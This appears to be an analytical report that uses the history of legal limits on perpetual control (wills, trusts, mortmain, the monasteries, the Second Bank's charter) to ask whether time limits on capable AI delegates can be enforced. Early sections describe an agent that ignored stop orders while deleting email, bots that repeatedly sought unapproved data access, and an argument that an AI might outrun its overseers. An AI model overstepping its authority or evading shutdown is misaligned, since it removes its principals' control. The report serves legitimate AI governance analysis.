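# Can time limits on an AI delegate be enforced once it outgrows the institutions that set them?

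## What is a legal limit on perpetual control, and why might it fail against an AI?

A legal limit on perpetual control is a rule that stops a person or institution from governing property or other people forever. English and American courts have applied such rules to wills and trusts, medieval kings applied them to Church land, and sovereigns and legislatures have applied them to companies by granting powers for a fixed term. People now give continuing authority to AI systems too, and may want that authority to end on a set date. A newer question is whether anyone could make it end if the system had by then become more capable than the courts and officials around it. The old limits are an obvious place to start.

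Anna Maria Burdett, of Gilmorton in Leicestershire, left her house to trustees and told them to block up the doors and windows of every room for twenty years, except the rooms she set aside for a housekeeper and his wife. Only then could her beneficiaries have it. The trustees had to inspect the house every three months, and any who neglected this would lose whatever the will gave them. Vice-Chancellor Bacon decided the case in 1882, in a judgment that Pawlowski (2022), in *Trust law miscellany*, calls succinct, to say the least. Bacon thought he must "unseal" the property, and he declared that the will had left it to nobody for those twenty years. Burdett was dead and could not resist the ruling, and her plan depended on living people who answered to the court.

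Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, had roughly the reverse experience in February 2026. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting her messages in bulk. She ordered it to stop from her phone, but it carried on, and according to Krebs on Security (2026), she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue's explanation is that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, when it shortens its record of a long session to fit the model's limited memory. So this was a malfunction, and nothing suggests that the agent was trying to hold on to anything. Still, withdrawing its authority had no effect, because the agent already had all the access it needed, whereas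 Burdett had needed other people's cooperation to get what she wanted.

### The vocabulary

*Dead-hand control* is control over property or people through the instructions of someone who has died. One Connecticut landowner's will restricted his land in central Waterbury to three-storey buildings and one-year leases. The restrictions might have lasted 75 years or more, but a court struck them out in 1926 (recounted by the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co*, 1975). Other owners try to control how their property is invested or who receives it, rather than how it is used. Hirsch and Wang (1992) argue in *A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand* that the law should treat these three kinds of control differently instead of asking only how long they last. A *perpetuity limit* is any legal rule that stops control from lasting indefinitely. The best known is the rule against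 perpetuities, which restricts how far ahead a will or trust can reach.

*Mortmain*, Old French for "dead hand", is the holding of land by an institution that never dies, historically the Church. When a medieval baron died, his land passed to an heir or went back to his lord, but an abbey kept its land no matter how many abbots died. A *charter* is a grant from a sovereign or legislature that creates a corporation and states its powers, sometimes for a fixed term. Elizabeth I gave the East India Company a fifteen-year charter in 1600.

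A *principal* is the person or body that gives someone else authority, and a *delegate* is whoever exercises it. In an example from Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a bar manager makes agreements with a drinks distributor on the bar's behalf. The bar is the principal and the manager is its delegate, whom lawyers would call an agent. According to *AI Agents are not ready*, the legal relationship arises when the principal shows that the agent is to act on their behalf, the agent consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. Engineers use "agent" more loosely, for a system (usually a large language model connected to software tools) that can pursue goals and act for a user. *AI agent agency* capitalises the legal term to distinguish the two meanings. This report uses "delegate" to avoid the confusion and to include bodies such as central banks, which hold authority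 from a legislature without being anyone's agent in the legal sense.

An *AI delegate* is an AI system with continuing authority to act or decide for people, not just to carry out single instructions. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) describes a hypothetical one that spends 18 months helping a lender decide which applicants qualify for a loan.

Finally, an *enforcer* is whoever can make a limit effective against a holder who would rather continue. Bacon was the enforcer against Burdett's trustees. Yue became the enforcer against her own agent, but only after she reached the right room. The principal and the enforcer may be different people, and with commercial AI it is not always clear who the enforcer would be. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the question of whether the software's vendor or the customer's chief information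 officer gets to shut it down.

### Refusing, taking and letting run out

Bacon's method was *nullity*, in which a court enforces a limit by refusing to give a claim or an act any legal effect. This takes little effort, because someone just has to bring the matter before a judge and the judge has to reject it. But it works only against a holder who needs the court to recognize the claim or act.

In the Missouri case, Louise Woodruff Johnston died in January 1973 and left a will directing her executor to demolish her house on a private street in St. Louis, sell the land and put the money into her estate. The house and land were worth $40,000 together. The empty lot would sell for at most $5,000 and demolition would cost $4,350, leaving the estate at most $650. Neighbours sued and lost at trial, but the Missouri Court of Appeals reversed the decision because carrying out the instruction would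 violate public policy. The judges reasoned that a living owner usually has selfish reasons not to wreck her own property, whereas there is "no check except the courts" on a dead owner's whims.

That check worked because Johnston needed an executor to carry out the demolition. A trust company would have had to arrange it, and a trust company can be expected to obey an injunction. The judges also cited a standard American statement of trust law, under which, for example, a trustee who follows instructions to throw $1,000 into the sea is liable to the estate. The refusal had force because there was a living person whom the court could make pay. The US Supreme Court stated the general principle in 1942, writing that "the dead hand rules succession only by sufferance," a line that Hirsch and Wang quote.

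Refusal can work on software too, as long as the software cannot act without approval. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes two agents built on xAI's Grok Bot that made 31 unapproved attempts in five days to get at a company's email, calendars, Slack messages and code. An employee had turned down one bot's offers of recurring work four times in one afternoon. The bot acknowledged this in writing but resumed its attempts the next morning. The employee's refusals had little effect, but all 31 attempts failed because the bots could reach the data only through a gateway that rejects any request a user has not approved within three minutes. The account comes from NewCore, the security company whose gateway blocked the requests, so it is not disinterested, though NewCore says xAI confirmed that the requests came from a background check-in feature.

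In *forfeiture*, officials enforce a limit by taking property or powers from the holder, as when a medieval king seized land that an abbey had acquired without his licence. Yue's run to her Mac mini was a small-scale example. Forfeiture takes more work than saying no, because someone has to find the thing, get to it, and overcome anybody who stands in the way. Land suits forfeiture well because it can't be hidden. Forfeiture can work even if the holder wants nothing more from the enforcer, but the holder must depend on assets within the enforcer's reach and be too weak to defend them.

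The powers of an AI delegate are harder to find than a field. One agent may have its own account in a customer database and also a token (a digital key) shared with two other automations. Help Net Security points out that when the agent is retired, nobody can say which of the shared permissions belong to it and which belong to programs still running. Deleting the agent from a dashboard doesn't cancel its keys. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, puts this kind of incomplete removal first among the risks for machine accounts. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill before an agent gets any access, in which the organization orders it to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything.

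*Lapse* means that an authority ends on a set date unless someone renews it. This is common in everyday law. LibreTexts' *Termination of Agency Relationship* explains that an agency agreement may run only for a set period or a single transaction. The principal's death also ends the agreement automatically, even if the other party has not heard the news. A will is an exception, because its instructions take effect at death. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) gives some weight to the example of the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency with full authority for no more than six months. For AI agents, Help Net Security recommends credentials that each allow one action and expire on their own, so that none has to be taken back afterward.

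Lapse works only if the holder really depends on renewal, though it seems to need the least effort because the enforcer only has to do nothing. If a dictator is still giving orders in the seventh month, people have to stop obeying him or remove him. An expired key still works unless the lock checks the date. Once a holder contests the lapse, someone has to refuse to recognise the power, as with nullity, or take it away, as with forfeiture. The end date does change who must act first, because the holder has to obtain a renewal, whereas without an end date the enforcer has to notice a problem and organise a revocation.

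Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a delegate can still make deals that bind the principal after the delegation ends, if the other party never learned that it had ended and reasonably believes the delegate may act for the principal. Refusal therefore works only if the people whose cooperation the delegate needs know that they should refuse.

### The argument

Put together, these distinctions give an argument with four premises.

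1. Past limits on perpetual control took effect through an outside enforcer.
2. They worked where the holder depended on that enforcer or was weaker than it.
3. An AI delegate may be neither dependent on its enforcer nor weaker than it.
4. No substitute for the enforcer is assured.

Therefore a time limit on an AI delegate may bind only on paper.

The first two premises are historical and can be checked against the record of wills, monasteries, companies and rulers. The second is easier to challenge because it tries to explain why limits worked, and rulers who gave up power on time without being forced to would count against it. The usual example is Cincinnatus, who was appointed dictator in 458 BC, resolved the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost argues that he is not an exception, because he belonged to a community that expected him to step down and could have made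 him suffer for refusing, and he never had a very large advantage over it.

Premise three is a forecast that an AI delegate could *outrun* its enforcer, meaning that it could keep acting despite everything the enforcer can do. Neither Yue's agent nor the Grok bots came close to that. Greater capability might not be enough, since a very capable system could still depend on electricity and hardware that other people control. Rost describes what would follow if the gap in ability became wide enough, though he does not predict such a system. He argues that delegation to bodies like central banks works because the legislature can monitor the delegate, judge its performance and revoke its authority. A delegate far more capable than its overseers may understand its principal much better than the principal understands it, and a formal power to override it is then not enough if nobody can use that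 power in practice. Homeland Security News Wire notes that the long-term warnings from researchers at AI companies are contested, but that buyers don't need to settle that dispute to ask whether today's agents will stop. Some difficulties also arise below superhuman ability. Kolt (2026) applies agency law and the economics of delegation to AI agents of the present kind and already finds limits in the conventional remedies.

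The fourth premise is the disputed one. The proposed substitutes include end dates so early that the enforcer is still the stronger party, limits inside the AI or its hardware, and enforcement by other AI systems. Much of the dispute concerns *corrigibility*, an AI system's disposition to accept correction, including being shut down, without resisting. Rost considers three ways a very capable system might come to have it. The system might value accepting constraints, but he regards that as the problem of aligning AI with human purposes under another name. Its architecture might make evasion impossible at any level of ability, but no one has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable. Or it might be unable to evade the constraints, which contradicts the assumption that it is so capable. He also leaves open the possibility that a system could reason its way to accepting correction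 because human trust is useful to governing well. And he allows that several systems checking one another might change parts of his analysis, which assumes a single one. So even Rost, who runs an organisation that studies this kind of governance and is pessimistic about much of it, counts corrigibility among the failures that technical progress might fix.

A sceptic could also object to the word "assured". Medieval kings legislated without any assurance that an abbey would give up its land. If a limit only has to hold about as reliably as the old ones did, the fourth premise is much harder to defend, and it matters a great deal how reliably the old ones held.

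## How did courts end the control of the dead?

English judges took centuries to work out limits on the dead that held well. In 1285 Parliament passed a statute that let a landowner create an *entail*, a grant of land to a person and "the heirs of his body". Each holder had the land for life. It then went to his eldest child, then to that child's eldest child, until the bloodline ran out. No holder could sell it outright. By the fifteenth century entails covered much of the land in England, according to *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, Cronan's history of attempts to keep property in one family forever. A holder could not easily mortgage the land and had little reason to improve it, and anyone who lent money against it could end up with nothing when the borrower died.

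Landholders escaped entails through a sham lawsuit called the *common recovery*. The holder had a friend sue him and claim to be the land's true owner. The holder called on a third man to defend the title, and the third man lost. The friend now owned the land free of the entail and transferred it back to the holder. In theory the holder's descendants lost nothing, because the third man owed them land of equal value, but the holder had deliberately chosen a man with no land. By 1472 the judges had made it clear that this worked. An Act of Parliament protected the dead grantor's plan, but the plan still failed once judges were willing to accept a staged case.

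The landowners' lawyers responded with new devices. In a *strict settlement*, a son about to marry gave up his future entail for an interest lasting only his lifetime, and the entail passed to his unborn children. No living adult then held the entailed land in possession, so there was nobody to sue in a common recovery, though the family had to repeat the arrangement in every generation. Other lawyers created successive life interests for sons, grandsons and great-grandsons, until a court restricted the practice in the 1580s. But each device was a legal document, so it took effect only as far as a judge would allow when somebody challenged it.

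The judges eventually settled on a general test. In the *Duke of Norfolk's Case* (1682), the Court of Chancery held that a future interest is good only if it is bound to take effect or fail within the lifetime of someone already alive. *Stanley v. Leigh* (1732) allowed a short or reasonable time after that person's death. *Stephens v. Stephens* (1736) fixed the extra time at 21 years, then the age of majority, and *Cadell v. Palmer* (1833) confirmed the whole period, with an allowance for a child still in the womb.

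John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor, stated the rule in one sentence. An interest is valid only if it is certain either to vest or to fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the interest was created, whom lawyers call a "life in being". A gift *vests*, roughly, when it is certain who gets it and no condition remains to be met. The rule therefore limits how long a gift can stay uncertain, and only indirectly how long the dead keep control. *Freedom of Disposition in American Succession Law* (Sitkoff, 2018) puts the practical limit at about 100 years, but notes that a gift that has technically vested escapes the rule even if nobody will enjoy it until the distant future.

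### A valid gift and a void one

Gray told judges to first interpret the will as if the rule did not exist, and then apply the rule "remorselessly" to whatever the will meant. He acknowledged that the rule's purpose was "to defeat intention".

Suppose a farmer dies in 1900. He leaves his farm to trustees, who must hold it for his daughter Alice for her life and then hand it to the first of her children to reach 21. Everything else he owns goes to his son Ben. Alice is 30 and has one child, Tom, who is 10.

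1. The gift to Alice's children comes into existence in 1900, because a will takes effect at death.
2. The "lives in being" are the people alive at that moment, including Alice, Ben and Tom.
3. Any child of Alice's must be born before she dies, so the last possible date for a child of hers to turn 21 is 21 years after her death.
4. Alice was alive in 1900. The gift must therefore vest within 21 years of the end of a life in being, or else fail because no child reaches 21. It is valid.

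The result changes if the farm goes instead to the first of Alice's children to reach 25. The first two steps stay the same. At the third step, the judge looks for any possible course of events in which the gift vests too late, and finds one. Alice could have a daughter, Rose, in 1901, and then Alice, Ben, Tom and everyone else who was alive in 1900 could die in 1903. The permitted period would run out in 1924, but Rose would not turn 25 until 1926. Because this could happen, the gift is void from the outset, for Tom as well as for Rose. Alice keeps the farm for her lifetime, and afterwards it goes to Ben with the rest of the estate.

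The judge does not consider how likely any of this is. If Alice had been eighty in 1900, the answer would have been the same, because courts treated a woman of any age as able to have another child. Lawyers call her the fertile octogenarian, and Sitkoff lists her among the absurdities that discredited the rule. In some American states, judges now wait to see what happens before they strike out a gift.

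A void gift will still be carried out if nobody objects, though. Suppose Alice dies in 1930, and the trustees are about to give the farm to Tom, who is forty and has read his grandfather's will. Ben sues, because he is entitled to whatever the farmer failed to give away validly, and the judge declares the gift to Alice's children void. The trustees now transfer the farm to Ben. If they gave it to Tom, they would breach their duty, and Sitkoff explains that a beneficiary can claim any profit a trustee made from a breach, even if it exceeds the beneficiary's loss. Once the land registry records Ben as the owner, banks will lend to him and buyers will buy from him. Tom has done nothing wrong and is not penalized, but he has no farm to sell or borrow against.

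Disappointed relatives, who want the money, and trustees and clerks, who want to avoid trouble, do most of the work.

### Why refusal was enough

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought it a mistake to regard this sort of refusal as a punishment. In *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argues against the view that all law consists of orders backed by threats. His example is the English Wills Act of 1837, which prescribes the number of witnesses a will needs. If someone signs with too few, his will is a "nullity", meaning it has no legal effect. He has failed to do something the law would have enabled him to do, but he hasn't broken any duty or committed an offence.

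*Let ’em Play*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, sets out Hart's test for telling a penalty from invalidity. A criminal law without its penalty still sets an intelligible standard. "Do not kill" makes sense even if the law doesn't say what happens to killers. But the rule that a will needs two witnesses has no point without invalidity, because a will with one witness would work just as well. Invalidity is therefore part of the rule itself, whereas a penalty is added to make people obey.

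The rule against perpetuities is the same kind of rule. The farmer who wrote "25" had no power to make gifts that took effect more than 21 years after a life in being, so his words beyond that point had no effect, but he committed no offence. Punishment would have been useless, because he was dead before anyone tested the will and no threat could have made him change it.

Hart's distinction doesn't mean that nullity is always enough. If an official with no authority to jail people has already jailed someone, a court can rule the order void, but somebody still has to release the prisoner. Nullity is enough by itself only against someone who, like Burdett and Johnston, still needs help from people who will follow the court's ruling.

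Hirsch and Wang restate the question of how long dead-hand control should last as how long living people should go on respecting the wishes of those who can no longer control property themselves. On this view, a dead person's control is always just other people's willingness to carry out instructions. The farmer's control over his farm in 1930 consists of trustees who consult his will, tenants who pay rent to those trustees, and a registrar who accepts the trustees' signatures. If they all stop, he has no control left for a court to end.

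In lectures from the 1760s, published by AdamSmithWorks as *Of Justice*, Adam Smith said people carry out a dead man's wishes from a "piety for the dead". They like to remember a friend's last words and do what he asked. They also imagine themselves in his dead body, distressed at seeing their wishes ignored. Smith thought the earliest wills at Rome rested on this feeling. A father whose son was in exile could only ask his neighbours not to take the estate, and they complied out of respect for him. But the feeling lasts only while the memory is fresh. Smith said that letting a man direct his property after death was a considerable step, but nothing compared with extending his power "to the end of the world". He called perpetual entails absurd. He thought an entail should at most benefit people already alive when the owner dies, since nobody can feel affection for the unborn. The judges' limit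 was similar but allowed an extra 21 years.

Smith was explaining a habit, but Thomas Jefferson denied that the living owed the dead anything of the kind. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, he argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, who may use it and take its produce while they live, and that the dead have "neither powers nor rights over it". In his view, a man's land returns to society when he dies, and his child or creditor can receive it only because society has made a law allowing it. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to John Cartwright*, from 1824, he added that the dead "are not even things", because the matter that made up their bodies is now part of other animals, vegetables and minerals, so there is nobody for the rights to belong to.

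Jefferson then took the argument much further than any court did. Using a French table of deaths, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any given moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that no public debt, law or constitution could rightfully bind anyone for longer. He anticipated the objection that the living are still free because they can repeal whatever they inherit. He answered that repeal is difficult in practice because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture the public councils, and bribery corrupts them. A law of limited duration is therefore "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". This is an early and rather good argument for lapse over revocation, and it does not depend on the 19-year figure.

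Jefferson claims that the dead have neither rights nor powers. The claim about rights is a moral one, and people who believe that we can wrong the dead will not accept it. Whether the dead have powers is a question of fact, and Jefferson seems right about the dead themselves, but many living people act on their behalf.

### The dead have living allies

Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, imagines a law that lets citizens write a perpetual vote into their wills, to be counted at every election along with the votes of the living. Most people would find this outrageous, yet Lam argues that common-law countries do much the same with money. Trillions of dollars in the American economy are tied up in carrying out the wishes of the dead. The state will enforce a condition in a will even if the state has no interest in it and every living person affected would rather drop it.

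The estate of Wellington R. Burt, a nineteenth-century railroad industrialist, shows how long a dead person's allies can keep enforcing his wishes. According to Lam, Burt spitefully ordered that his wealth stay locked up until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime. The rule against perpetuities allows at most this period, a life in being plus twenty-one years. Trustees and courts enforced the order after Burt died, and none of his descendants inherited for ninety-one years.

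American courts have been especially loyal to the wishes of a trust's founder. In England, *Saunders v. Vautier* (1841) established that the beneficiaries can end a trust if they are all adults and all agree, whatever the founder wanted. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a Massachusetts court held that even unanimous beneficiaries cannot end a trust if doing so would defeat a material purpose of the founder, and most other states followed. A majority of state legislatures, competing for trust business, have also repealed or loosened the rule against perpetuities so that a trust can last for centuries or forever. *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control* (Waggoner, 2010) reports that the American Law Institute has called this movement ill advised. The repeals show that an enforcer can give up its own power to enforce a time limit.

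This shows that the dead don't lose control automatically, but not that their control can survive a court that has decided to end it. Their allies are living people and institutions whose hold on the property depends on the law. A trustee has authority because a court recognises him, and the court can remove him for dishonesty or a serious breach. A bank that holds the money wants to keep its licence, and an heir who wants to sell needs a title that buyers will accept. In Lam's imagined election, the dead could keep voting only as long as officials counted their votes. States that repealed the rule can also enact it again. Cronan drafts a model statute for this purpose, and argues that judges in states such as South Dakota could reach a similar result by reading the existing statutes differently.

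The reply has two weaknesses. A trustee on a distant island may be beyond the reach of a Boston court, so that only the island's own courts can act, if they choose to. The reply also assumes that a judge can replace trustees or make them pay, which might not be true of an AI trustee.

Still, courts have overridden founders' instructions even when they meant to serve the founders. Joseph Pulitzer's will required his trustees to keep the *New York World*, the newspaper he had owned, and in 1931 a New York court released them from that instruction because the paper had failed. The judges could say they were protecting Pulitzer's larger purpose of providing for his family, and perhaps they were, but they decided for him that this purpose mattered more than keeping the paper.

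That power has grown as the rule has declined. Adam Hirsch, reviewing the legal historian Lawrence Friedman's essay *Immortal Longings* for Jotwell in 2025, observes that American courts used to enforce the conditions in private trusts strictly but can now alter them when circumstances change. He thinks the two developments are connected, because the living would not tolerate a perpetual trust whose terms nobody could update. If he is right, the states that now allow such trusts have kept a way to revise them later. Revision is less certain than the old rule, because a judge has to be persuaded in each case, whereas the rule voided a gift whatever the judge thought of it.

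### Charities

Charitable trusts are a harder case because the law lets them last forever, and usually no relative is waiting to collect the property. State attorneys general might have enforced limits on the founders' control, but they instead have staff who make sure trustees carry out the founders' wishes. Those wishes can be peculiar. Lam mentions trusts for abandoned guinea pigs and for military helicopters, an endowed professorship of parapsychology, and a part of a college dormitory reserved for people of Confederate ancestry.

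Courts can change a charity's terms under a doctrine called *cy pres*, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible". When the terms become impossible or impractical to carry out, a judge may replace them with something similar. The founder must have had a "general charitable intent", which means that he would have preferred altered terms to seeing the gift fail and the money go back to his heirs. In principle this leaves the founder in charge, but Hirsch says in Jotwell that judges are inclined to find such an intent even where it is improbable, including when doing so stops a bigoted founder's trust from discriminating. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many states have adopted, courts now presume the intent. An opponent may try to disprove it during the first twenty-one years, but nobody can after that. Hirsch concludes that in the long run these trusts preserve their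 founders' names but little of what the founders wanted.

Courts sometimes preserve the name a donor chose, even at a financial cost. Paul Smith's College in New York stands on land that came with a condition about the college's name. Decades later, the philanthropist Joan Weill offered $20 million to rescue the college from insolvency if it added her name to Smith's. The courts upheld the original condition, and Lam thinks this is typical. In most such disputes, he says, judges ask what the donor's document requires rather than whether the money would now do more good elsewhere.

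Lam and Hirsch disagree about how much of the founder's will survives, but in both accounts it survives because judges let it. In the Paul Smith case, the court read the terms of the gift and refused to permit the new name, and nothing in the case suggests that it lacked the power to permit it. Lam forcefully criticizes judges for this. Although the complaint is serious for anyone who wants the dead to have less influence, it isn't evidence that the dead can resist judges.

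But *cy pres* changes a charity's purpose without ending the charity. Its trustees can still invest its money, hire lawyers, argue for its survival and choose their successors. In that respect, an old foundation is more like a medieval abbey than like a dead farmer, who can do none of these things.

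## How did states end the control of institutions that do not die?

States did limit institutions like the abbeys, though usually with more trouble than the judges had with farmers who had died. Five well-known cases show different mechanisms they used, roughly in order of how well the holder could resist. The cases aren't a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

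### Land given to the Church

A medieval lord made money when his tenants died. He could charge the heir a fee, run the land for his own profit while the heir was a child, or take the land back if there was no heir. An abbey never died, so a lord lost this income for good when his tenant gave a field to monks. *The Statute of 1279 and Its Antecedents* (1982) traces the landlords' complaints back to the late twelfth century. The king, the great lords and the lesser lords all feared the Church's influence, but they had different problems, and the restrictions they obtained reflect the bargaining between them.

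In November 1279 Edward I banned all further transfers of land into mortmain. In the text translated in Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*, he objects that such transfers withdraw services "provided for the defence of the realm". Land transferred in breach of the ban was forfeited to whoever enforced it. Suppose a knight gave a field to an abbey in January 1280. His immediate lord had a year to enter the field and keep it for himself and his heirs. If he did not, the next lord up had six months to do the same, and so on up the chain. If no lord acted, the king would take the field and grant it to a new tenant in return for services toward the kingdom's defence.

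Edward had no officials who could watch every abbey in England, so it made sense to reward the lords, who were already watching. Their position was much like that of Ben, the farmer's son, who sued because he stood to get the farm. But a lord might be fond of the abbey, or the abbot might have paid him to do nothing.

The ban soon had exceptions. *The Mortmain Licensing System, 1280-1307* (2004) reports that within six months of the statute, the king's chancery issued the first licence to give land to the Church. A complicated bureaucracy followed that controlled even transfers between Church owners. Officials inquired into what the king and others would lose by a gift, and the lords between the king and the donor had to consent. In 1325 Edward II accepted a payment to let Edmund Mabanck give the nuns of Godstow a house in Fleet Street. Later kings increasingly used licences to raise money,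 which gave the limit's chief enforcer a reason to grant exceptions.

Donors could also try to avoid the statute through a *use*. The donor gave land to a few friends, who became its legal owners and promised to pass the profits to the monks. The monks then held no land for a lord to seize. An old encyclopaedia article, *Mortmain*, blames the courts of equity, which clergymen ran at the time, for treating the friends as bound in conscience to pay.

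The king's ordinary judges ignored such promises. The cases collected in the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Equity* are later and mostly concern families, but they show how differently the common-law courts and Chancery treated these arrangements. Around 1420 Thomas Messynden complained to the chancellor, who was also Bishop of Durham, because he had no remedy at common law. His father had trusted four men with some land, and they were refusing to hand it over to Thomas when he turned 18, as they were supposed to. In 1464 a common-law judge told a lawyer that his facts would help him in Chancery but not "here in this court". Both courts were the king's, so an arrangement that one refused to recognise could survive because the other enforced it.

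Parliament closed the gap for the Church in 1391. Under the statute printed in *Richard II*, a collection of that king's laws, anyone who held land to the use of a religious house had until the next Michaelmas, 29 September, to get a licence or dispose of the land, or he would forfeit it. The statute also covered guilds and towns, which don't die either. Parliament now considered who received the profits from land as well as who legally owned it. Families kept employing uses for their own purposes, and these eventually developed into the modern trust.

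The restrictions seem to have had some effect. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer report in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (2015) that donors founded about 600 monasteries in the century after the Norman Conquest of 1066 but far fewer after 1300, and they attribute the decline to changes in the law. Pious families instead endowed chantries, private chapels where a priest prayed for them. Changing fashions in piety and a worsening economy also contributed to the decline. The king also had help from townspeople, who *Mortmain in Medieval Boroughs* says were fighting the clergy over taxes and jurisdiction long before Luther.

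The statutes applied only to new acquisitions and could not end existing ownership, so an abbey that owned a field in 1278 could still own it in 1535.

### The dissolution of the monasteries

England and Wales had 825 monasteries by 1535. Heldring and colleagues, following the historian R. H. Tawney, say they held about a third of all the land in England. In his doctoral thesis, *God and Mammon*, Peyton (2025) uses an older estimate of their gross income, £161,853 a year, and puts it at roughly 11 per cent of English agricultural production. The two figures are closer than they look, because the monasteries lived mostly on rent, which is only part of what land produces.

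Before seizing monastic property, Henry VIII had his commissioners compile the *Valor Ecclesiasticus*, a 1535 survey of Church property that listed each monastery's possessions and yearly income. Early in 1536 Parliament dissolved every house with an income below £200. According to the Anne Boleyn Files, a popular history site that reprints the Act, the heads of these houses received pensions, while their monks and nuns could leave religious life or move to a larger monastery. The Act spared the great abbeys. Many of their abbots sat in the House of Lords but did not stop the Act, perhaps because they thought they were safe.

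The serious resistance came from people outside the monasteries. In October 1536 an armed revolt began in Lincolnshire and spread to Yorkshire, where a lawyer named Robert Aske led it and named it the Pilgrimage of Grace. Historians have long argued about what the rebels wanted. Peyton compared the places where they mustered with the *Valor*'s record of monastic property, and found that monastic land was the only factor that consistently predicted revolt. Parishes with more of it were more likely to rise, and they rose sooner. The link was much stronger where tenants probably farmed the land than where hired labourers probably did, which suggests that many rebels feared eviction by a new owner.

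They were also, for a time, stronger than the king. According to a London Review of Books review of R. W. Hoyle's history of the rising, they had perhaps fifty thousand armed men in nine regional armies and held all of England north of the River Trent. Lord Darcy, who held Pontefract Castle for Henry, could raise 260 fighting men and surrendered it. Henry had made things worse by disbanding an army of about twenty thousand when the unrest in Lincolnshire subsided. His commander, the Duke of Norfolk, was so heavily outnumbered at Doncaster that he could only negotiate, and he exceeded his instructions by agreeing to a truce.

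In December the rebels demanded, among much else, that Henry undo his entire break with Rome. They settled for a general pardon, some concessions about the monasteries, and a promise that a parliament would meet in the North, and then went home. Aske spent Christmas as the king's guest. A small, badly prepared revolt in the new year gave Henry an excuse to go back on the settlement, and he executed Aske, Darcy and others in 1537. The promised parliament never met. History Review (2000) judges the rising more favorably than older accounts did because its strength forced Henry into a tactical withdrawal, although that withdrawal lasted only a few months.

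The revolt may have doomed the monasteries it was meant to protect. *The Dissolution of the Monasteries* (2011) argues that Henry cared more about asserting his authority and reforming religion than about money. On this account, he originally meant to reform monastic life and hardened his policy only after the rebellion. After the revolt, the great abbeys surrendered to his commissioners one at a time, the last by 1540. The Act of 1539 that gave the king their property, printed in Ramsey Abbey's *Act for the Dissolution of the Greater Monasteries*, describes the abbots as acting "of their own free and voluntary minds". That same year Henry had the abbots of Glastonbury, Reading and Colchester hanged, while most of the others accepted pensions.

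Henry then quickly sold much of the land to courtiers, speculators and local gentry. He needed the money for war, but the sales also created a large group of rich people who would lose their estates if anyone restored the monasteries. When his daughter Mary I brought back Catholic worship in the 1550s, she had to let the buyers keep the land. Peyton finds that in Devon, families with the buyers' surnames were still unusually wealthy well into the nineteenth century.

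In the autumn of 1536, Henry, the enforcer, was plainly weaker than the rebels but won anyway. Norfolk's skill as a talker and Aske's vanity can't fully explain this. The rebels wanted things that only a king could give them, such as a pardon, a parliament and different ministers. According to the London Review of Books, very little stood between them and London, yet they could not bring themselves to march on it. They still believed they needed Henry's consent. A holder, or a holder's ally, can depend on the enforcer in this way even when it has the stronger army.

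### The Second Bank of the United States

In 1816 Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States for twenty years. The federal government owned a fifth of the stock, and private investors owned the rest. The bank held the government's deposits, its notes were used as money nationwide, and it could make credit easy or scarce for the state banks. Nicholas Biddle, who became its president in 1823, had more influence over the American economy than most elected officials did.

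The charter would lapse in March 1836. Biddle asked for a renewal four years early, in January 1832, because he thought President Andrew Jackson wouldn't dare reject a popular bank just before an election. Congress passed the bill. Jackson vetoed it on 10 July, the Senate failed to override him, and he won re-election comfortably in November.

The charter's end date gave Jackson a large advantage. Had the charter been perpetual, he would have needed majorities in both houses of Congress to repeal it, which he clearly lacked, since both had just voted to renew it. Because it was due to expire, his opponents had to pass a renewal, and they needed two-thirds of each house to override his veto. This case seems to support Jefferson's preference for laws that expire over laws that must be repealed.

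Jackson did not trust the charter's expiry alone to end the bank's power, though. The bank still had more than three years to win over a new Congress, and he believed it was using its money to buy politicians. So in 1833 he decided to stop depositing federal money there. The charter gave this power to the Secretary of the Treasury, William Duane, who refused to use it. Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who began sending the government's revenue to selected state banks that autumn and drew down the federal deposits left in Biddle's bank.

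Biddle called in loans. The bank was losing its largest depositor and had to lend less, and historians still disagree about how much of the contraction was necessary. But Biddle deliberately went further than he had to. In a letter of January 1834 he wrote that only evidence of suffering would have any effect on Congress. Firms failed, and when delegations of businessmen came to Washington to beg for relief, Jackson told them to go and see Biddle.

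Biddle's tightening of credit was an attempt by a delegate to coerce its principal, and it went badly. The Senate censured Jackson, but in April the House voted 134 to 82 against giving the bank a new charter. Merchants who had supported Biddle, and whose support he still needed for a renewal, began to blame him for their losses and pressed him to relent. He had eased credit by September. The threat might have been more effective if the bank had wanted something that didn't require a vote.

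The federal charter expired on schedule, but the bank did not close. Two weeks earlier, the Pennsylvania legislature had given it a new charter in return for large payments to the state. The bank kept its president, its Philadelphia headquarters and most of its shareholders. It also continued to reissue the old federal bank's notes until Congress made this a crime in 1838. It failed in 1841, after bad speculations and a financial crisis.

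When its charter lapsed, the bank lost the authority that Congress had granted, and the federal deposits never came back. But the bank itself survived, because it found another government willing to recognise it. Even this kind of time limit later became rare, as American states allowed most companies to exist in perpetuity.

### The Massachusetts Bay Company

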